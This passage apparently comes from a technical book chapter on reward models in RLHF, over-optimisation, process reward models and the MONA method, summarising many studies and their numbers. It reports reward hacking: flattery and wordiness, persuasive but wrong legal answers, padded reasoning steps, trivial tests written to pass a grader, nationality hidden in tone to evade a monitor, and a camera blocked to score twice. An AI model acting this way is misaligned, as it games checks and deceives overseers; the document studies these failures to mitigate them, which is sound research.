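The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained with the logistic formula from the previous section, so only differences between its scores are meaningful.

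In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't record which of these qualities the rater cared about. The reward model has to infer this from many such choices, and it can do so incorrectly.

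### Scores, critics and group averages

The reward model scores only finished answers, so if each token counts as an action, the score comes with the last token. But the penalty applies at every token, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for the third stage, uses a second network called the critic. The critic takes an unfinished answer and predicts the final score minus any penalties still to come. The reward model supplies the reward, and the critic is the value function.

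Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. If the finished answers score 2 and −1, the unfinished sentence has a value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, ignoring penalties. The advantage is 0.9 for "Canberra" and −2.1 for "Sydney". PPO makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

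Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with an average. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. If four answers score 2, 2, 2 and −1, the mean is 1.25, so three answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the fourth has −2.25. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if only one word was wrong.

Neither the critic nor the group average can correct the reward model's errors, just as the corridor agent's value estimates could not reveal a faulty sensor. If the reward model scores a kind of answer too highly, the critic learns to predict the inflated score. In GRPO, the inflated score directly raises that answer's advantage.

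### Each reply as a single step

Most RLHF systems train the model as if the conversation ended with its reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this treats each reply as a one-step task, which is equivalent to using a discount rate of zero between turns. Yet assistants such as ChatGPT hold conversations in which one reply affects what happens next.

Suppose a user describes a rash. One reply guesses at a diagnosis, and another asks how long the rash has lasted. The question is useful only because it allows a better diagnosis later. With a discount rate of zero, training ignores later rewards, so it favours the question only if the question's score includes the rater's view of what will follow. In that case, the score is a judgement of value or advantage, even though training uses it as a reward.

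Knox and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes more sense if the reward model's score is interpreted as the optimal advantage. The best reply is then the one with the highest score, whatever the discount rate. If the score is a reward, as is usually assumed, developers need to justify ignoring all later turns, and they have not done so. The training code is the same under both interpretations.

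The difference matters if a developer reuses the scores as rewards over a whole conversation. If each clarifying question scores 2 and a diagnosis scores 3 and ends the conversation, the assistant earns more reward by asking more questions before diagnosing, just as the corridor agent never left when its learned advantages were too high.

### How far the policy has moved

The penalty in the third stage uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

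KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. The divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. If a model that gave two answers equally often now gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

Training maximises

E[score] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

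where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers were equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 88% when β is 0.5 and over 99.99% when β is 0.1.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample n answers, and return the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-n, the divergence is

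KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

as long as repeated answers are rare. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives about 3.6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured how answer quality changes as the divergence grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

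The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a governs the early gains and b the later losses, and their values differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start of optimisation, because its slope becomes infinite there.

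The formulas also determine how far past the peak a policy can go before it loses all its gains. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times that of its own peak.

As proxies grew larger, b fell roughly logarithmically, so policies could gain more before the decline. Proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

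Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, although its gold score peaked higher. A divergence of ten nats therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Adding a KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score at a given divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

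The formula suggests that fresh labels would help more. If a developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain increases by bd ln k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances d from successive rounds add up, which the study did not test.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Other kinds of error can affect the true score differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

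### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the score:

score(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore substitute this expression into the logistic formula and train the policy to predict people's choices. The policy serves as its own reward model, and no reinforcement learning is needed.

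Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policies trained with these algorithms also over-optimise. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

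As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from the 2022 study also fitted these win rates well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall more clearly than they support one exact formula.

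The cause of this is less obvious when no reward model has to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues point to how little the training objective constrains the policy. The objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each recorded pair, so a policy can fit the data while moving probability to answers that nobody has compared. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers often fall during training, which is consistent with this explanation.

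Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, there was no clear relationship between how accurately a policy predicted the preferred answer in a comparison and how good its summaries were.

### How much optimisation the data supports

The 2022 study found that more comparisons helped, but no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is at most

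σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. For the best of 100 answers, K is about 3.6, which gives a limit of 2.69σ. With a perfect grader, the average gain is 2.51σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

To test the effect of M, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

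For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The ln M curve fitted slightly better than the √(ln M) curve when the labels were noisy. When the labels were noiseless, the evidence for √(ln M) over ln M was clearer with the two larger proxies.

The result implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Under the upper bound, ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means sampling ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that a smaller gain is achievable, with √M instead of M inside the logarithm, which would justify only about half that increase.

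Collecting more comparisons has sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37% if p is 1, or 84% if p is 0.01.

The formula bounds how much a policy can gain but does not predict how far quality will fall if a developer exceeds the budget. The experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled answers, and all labels were based on the gold model. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human raters and full policy training to future work.

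### What policies exploit

A policy can exploit any feature that the reward model overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists wordiness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also mentions emojis and particular phrases. Such features are often easier to produce than better answers. An apology or a compliment takes a few tokens, while correcting a mistake may require knowledge the policy doesn't have.

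Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of a DPO policy's implicit score depended on answer length alone. Length explained more of the score in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Penalising length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

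Training can also make wrong answers look more convincing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after GRPO training. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and fixed only 4 of its earlier mistakes, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

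The decline began early in the 476 steps of training:

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions | Lawyerly appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.937 |

The sample is small, and the drop from step 15 to step 45 is 14 questions. Even so, a developer watching the recorded divergence would have had little warning. If that figure is an average per token, as training logs often report, the total divergence for a 300-token answer was about 2 nats at step 45.

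A model's explanations can also imitate good reasoning. "Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task" cites an experiment that optimised a model's prompt instead of its weights. One change to the prompt raised agreement between the model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

Sometimes the rater, not the reward model, makes the mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would still have rewarded this trick. Experiments with a gold model cannot detect such errors, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition.

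### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty limits how much a policy changes on average, but a few extreme scores can strongly affect the average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point.

Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x². About one answer in a million then gets a score above 1,000 by mistake, and these scores average about 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 20. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08 nats.

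The policy can get the same increase with even less divergence by using rarer errors. If the increase comes only from answers that score above a million, the policy needs to give them just once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. Its answers are still no better, on average, than the original model's. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

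Kwa and colleagues show that measuring KL divergence on the states a policy visits, instead of on its actions, does not remove this weakness. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their penalty, is stricter here. It is about 100 in both versions of the example, although it too could shrink towards zero if the tail were heavier.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

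Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using random text for both and answers from a chat model for one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though random text gave ambiguous results for the larger model. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

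The theorem therefore describes a failure that these reward models may not have. Training might not find the harmful policies even if they exist, and capping the reward would rule them out. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so light tails alone do not make a reward model safe to optimise.

### Ensembles and other remedies

One way to catch errors is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining scores from groups of five models trained on the same data with different random seeds. If four models give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8, its average is 4, which is higher than that of another answer that all five score at 3.5.

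| Combined score | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3.5 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 3.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | 3.5 |

The average still favours the disputed answer, while the other two methods favour the one on which the models agree.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, or 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the plain average over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

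With PPO, the cautious methods only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. The penalty was clearly useful here, unlike in the 2022 study, because the ensemble allowed it to be much weaker.

Ensembles cannot detect mistakes that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like the ones Coste and colleagues used. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this finding with a proof that independent errors cancel out as an ensemble grows, but the resulting policy still optimises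 any bias its members share.

Running several reward models also takes more memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model and trains the policy against a pessimistic version of its scores. AdvPO needs the data used to train the reward model, and developers using someone else's model may not have it.

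Huang and colleagues instead update the reward model during policy training, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. This raised the win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for answer length. The method needs no new human labels because it learns from the answers the reward model rates highest and lowest. If the reward model ranks these answers in the wrong order, the update reinforces the mistake.

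Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes an answer more or less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse that sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the answer's advantage within its group, h is the list of numbers that the last layer receives for that answer, and h̄ is the group's average of these lists. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. If ε is 0.1, an answer with a Δ of 1 keeps 90% of its advantage, and one with a Δ of 0.2 keeps half. If Δ is 0.05, the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update.

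The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to human-written ones. "No remedy" is a variant of GRPO, "ensemble" subtracts a penalty for variance, and BSPO is the method from "Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization".

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
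|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No remedy | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in four of these five settings and in a sixth with a larger Pythia model. It helped the smallest model most, but on summaries with Qwen 1.5B it did no better than training without a remedy and much worse than BSPO. On instructions with Qwen 3B, it beat the starting model by less than the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning without a remedy made both models worse on instructions.

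The ensemble's poor results do not directly contradict those of Coste and colleagues, because Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models instead of five. However, larger reward models did not help Pythia 1B.

SignCert-PO added almost nothing to training time, while AdvPO made each step about 45% slower on Pythia 1B. But SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without their method.

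They also chose each method's settings by gold-model win rate. A developer training on real human preferences has no gold model and would have to tune these methods some other way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

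## Rewarding the individual steps of a model's work

The reward models in the previous section score finished answers. A long proof, or a task that takes an agent dozens of actions, may contain many good steps and one fatal mistake, and a single score at the end does not show where the mistake was. A process reward model scores each step. Developers first used these models to choose among candidate solutions, and they worked well for this. Using their scores as rewards in training has proved harder. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of process reward models much less than those of models that score whole answers.

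### Three meanings of a step score

Suppose a language model has a 40% chance of solving a maths problem when it starts, and then writes four steps.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 80% | +40 points |
| Makes a sign error | No | 10% | −70 points |
| Notices the error and fixes it | Yes | 80% | +70 points |

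A step's score can measure any of the quantities in these three columns. Correctness is how a teacher would mark the step. The chance of success after the step is a value, and the change in that chance is an advantage. A step that only restates the problem is correct and leaves the model with a fair chance of success, so its correctness and value are both above zero. Its advantage is zero because the step makes no progress.

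The meaning of a step's score depends on where the training labels come from. In PRM800K, a public dataset, people marked whether each step was correct. Automatic labels usually estimate a value, even when researchers call it correctness. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that gives each attempt a 25% chance of success passes this test about 90% of the time.

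### Why padding wins

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so ten steps that score 0.8 each earn a total of 8, while three steps that score 0.9 each earn 2.7. The longer solution earns about three times as much, even though each of its steps is worse. If the scores are values, this is the corridor designer's mistake of using values as rewards. Scores for correctness have the same problem, because a solution can contain any number of correct but useless steps.

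Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success gives a different result. If both solutions start from a 50% chance, ten steps that end at 80% receive a total reward of 0.3, and three steps that end at 90% receive 0.4. The intermediate chances cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so a hundred steps that leave the chance unchanged add nothing to the total. Rewarding value is therefore safe from padding if the rewards are differences that cancel, and it can also be safe if the agent does not sum the rewards.

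Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with neither condition met, adding the step scores to a reward for the right answer. On a question about a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" without doing any of the work, and these scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42, which took well over a hundred steps because no step can score above 1.

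On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with only the reward for right answers raised it to 30.6%.

They tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can lower the total reward but never raise it. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are summed from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving only that step's score and the reward for the right answer. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a percentage point above training without step scores. Most results on five other models also favoured the repaired scores, but the gains over rewarding only the right answer were modest.

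### Padding an average

Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a model can still benefit from padding its solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of steps that counted as correct. If a solution has two correct steps and one wrong one, 67% of its steps are correct. Splitting each correct step into ten raises the share to 95% without fixing the mistake.

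In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write critiques of them and pick the better one. With only two options, a model can often pick correctly for bad reasons, so the researchers added a process reward for critiques that matched those written by people.

They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, so they switched to the F1 score, which also reflects the share of the model's points that match the human's. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for picking the better answer fell.

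Repeating a point could raise a model's score. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus three irrelevant ones, for an F1 score of 0.33. If the model repeats the matching point five more times, and the scorer counts every repetition as a match, its F1 score rises to 0.57. That would be enough to earn the process reward, which Wang and colleagues gave for any score above 0.5.

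To counter this, they told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar patch for maths, a penalty of 0.3 for reasoning that repeats itself without reaching the answer. Such patches work only against tricks that somebody has already noticed.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing the step scores is the main cause of reward hacking when models are rewarded for individual steps. Models they trained on summed scores learned to output thinking steps without solving the problem. The researchers illustrate why with a training example in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six attempt it.

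| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

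When the scores are summed, training makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely. Even step 4, which is correct, gets a negative total because mistakes follow it. A model that plans and then stops collects the high scores and avoids the low ones.

The proposed replacement is the minimum of the remaining scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, every step up to and including the worst mistake becomes less likely, much as it would if the model had received a low reward for a wrong answer. Padding no longer helps either, since ten steps at 0.8 now count as 0.8 and three steps at 0.9 count as 0.9. In training, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives low scores much more weight.

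They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. With the minimum score, training was stable for much longer. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. "Known answers" means a reward of 1 for matching the right answer, and the last column combines step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems.

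| Starting model | Before training | Known answers only | Step scores only, minimum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 average overstates the combined method's advantage, which comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions. The combined method scored 82.5% there, and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0. The gain in speed is clearer. On one benchmark, training with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on known answers.

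Scoring a solution by its lowest step score penalizes mistakes but not omissions. When trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at training step 270. Adding a reward based on the known answers prevented it.

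Using known answers did not fully prevent reward hacking. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither kind of reward detected the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. They measure that chance by having a separate policy, the prover, finish the solution. If they used the chance of success of the model being trained, the step rewards would add no information, because a policy-gradient method already credits each step with that change.

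A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can recover from almost any mistake. Suppose a step raises the trained model's own chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover takes the best of four attempts by that model, its chance rises from 34% to 59%. If it takes the best of 32, its chance rises only from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the step gets little credit. In tests that used the step scores to guide a search for solutions, a best-of-four prover worked better than a best-of-two or best-of-32 prover.

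When the reward was the strong prover's chance of solving the problem, instead of the change in that chance, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so rephrasing has a high value even though it makes no progress.

Rewarding progress worked much better. For models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by more than 7% compared with rewarding only the final answer, and the 2-billion-parameter model learned about six times as efficiently. The smaller model was the best prover for both. This fits the argument that a prover should distinguish good steps from bad ones, not merely succeed.

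Over a whole solution, the changes in the prover's chance of success add up to the final result minus its chance at the start. But the training method of Setlur and colleagues doesn't sum these changes. It credits each step with its own change and with the expected final result. A prover that ranks steps very differently from the trained model can therefore mislead training, and their theorem guarantees less improvement as this disagreement grows. A designer who sums the changes has to compute them as exact differences of one scoring function so that the intermediate scores cancel. If a network instead predicts the changes directly and overrates each useless step by 0.01, a hundred useless steps earn a total of 1.

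### Paying a forecast that the agent does not add up

The other safe arrangement keeps the forecast of value in the reward but changes how the agent optimises it. In the corridor, suppose the agent receives, for each action, the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square. On square 4, it receives 10 for leaving and 9 for staying. An agent that considers only what it receives next leaves, but one that adds up everything it will receive stays, because 9 on every step is worth 90.

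Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later and gives that forecast as a reward. Training then optimises each action for that step's reward alone, which is the same as using a discount factor of zero. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

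MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the current state and reward but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence the later ones too. An agent trained with MONA may still have a reason to fool the overseer about the current step.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

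In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass, such as tests that all expected the same output. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

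In another, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced this agent's accuracy but had no effect on the MONA agent, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

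The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion the researchers had expected.

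The reward has to be based on a forecast of an action's results, because measuring the actual results brings back the incentive that MONA removes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rewarded each summary according to the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still optimising only one step.

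### The cost of looking one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the overseer's forecast is the optimal value function. If the forecast is the value function of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers are less reliable. When the researchers added noise to the forecast in the box-pushing task, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made the camera trick more likely.

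MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. The three experiments are little help in estimating how much performance is lost this way, because the extra reward that ordinary training found in each came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking.

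MONA also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

A related problem arises when each step looks useful but the agent never finishes. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers, with another model scoring each turn. The training update credited each turn with its score relative to the same turn in other attempts, plus a share of the final result. Although the update never added up the scores of later turns, the agent still learned to keep calling tools until it used up its allowance.

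| Training | Average score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With step scores throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With step scores, then phased out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Looking at the footage again can seem sensible on any turn. A one-step agent finishes only if the judge rates finishing above actions like that, as in the corridor, where finishing earned a reward of 10 and the alternative earned 9. Zhao and colleagues got the best results by using step scores early in training and reducing their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. Most of the benefit came on the longest of their four kinds of task, where the model had learned little from the final result alone.

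*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same failure in web agents that fill in form fields forever and never submit the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds would stop this, but an agent that fails every early attempt would receive no reward to learn from. The book recommends rewarding verified progress from the start, and waiting until the agent sometimes succeeds before making efficiency bonuses strictly conditional on success.

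## Whether trained models pursue reward itself

Training makes behaviour that scores well more common, because of how reinforcement learning algorithms work. It takes separate evidence to show that a trained agent aims at the score, meaning that it would act differently if it came to believe that something else scored better. People often confuse these two claims when they say that the boat in CoastRunners wanted points. The boat had no concept of a score, so it was not aiming at one.

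Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means working out what would score well and acting on the answer. A model can do either without the other:

| | Hacks the reward | Does not hack the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Decides that hard-coding the test answers would score higher, and does it | Considers hard-coding the answers, but expects a grader to catch it |
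| Does not seek reward | The boat | Solves the task as intended without thinking about the score |

The grader in these examples is not necessarily the one used in training. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "score-seeking", because the model may be trying to please any overseer it imagines.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Many people who worried about AI assumed that such agents would want reward more or less by definition. Turner's argument applies mainly to policy-gradient methods, and it has four main premises:

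1. Reward only scales the training update, so the agent doesn't have to perceive the reward or represent it.
2. The update strengthens whatever computations produced the action. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations were probably about rubbish and bins.
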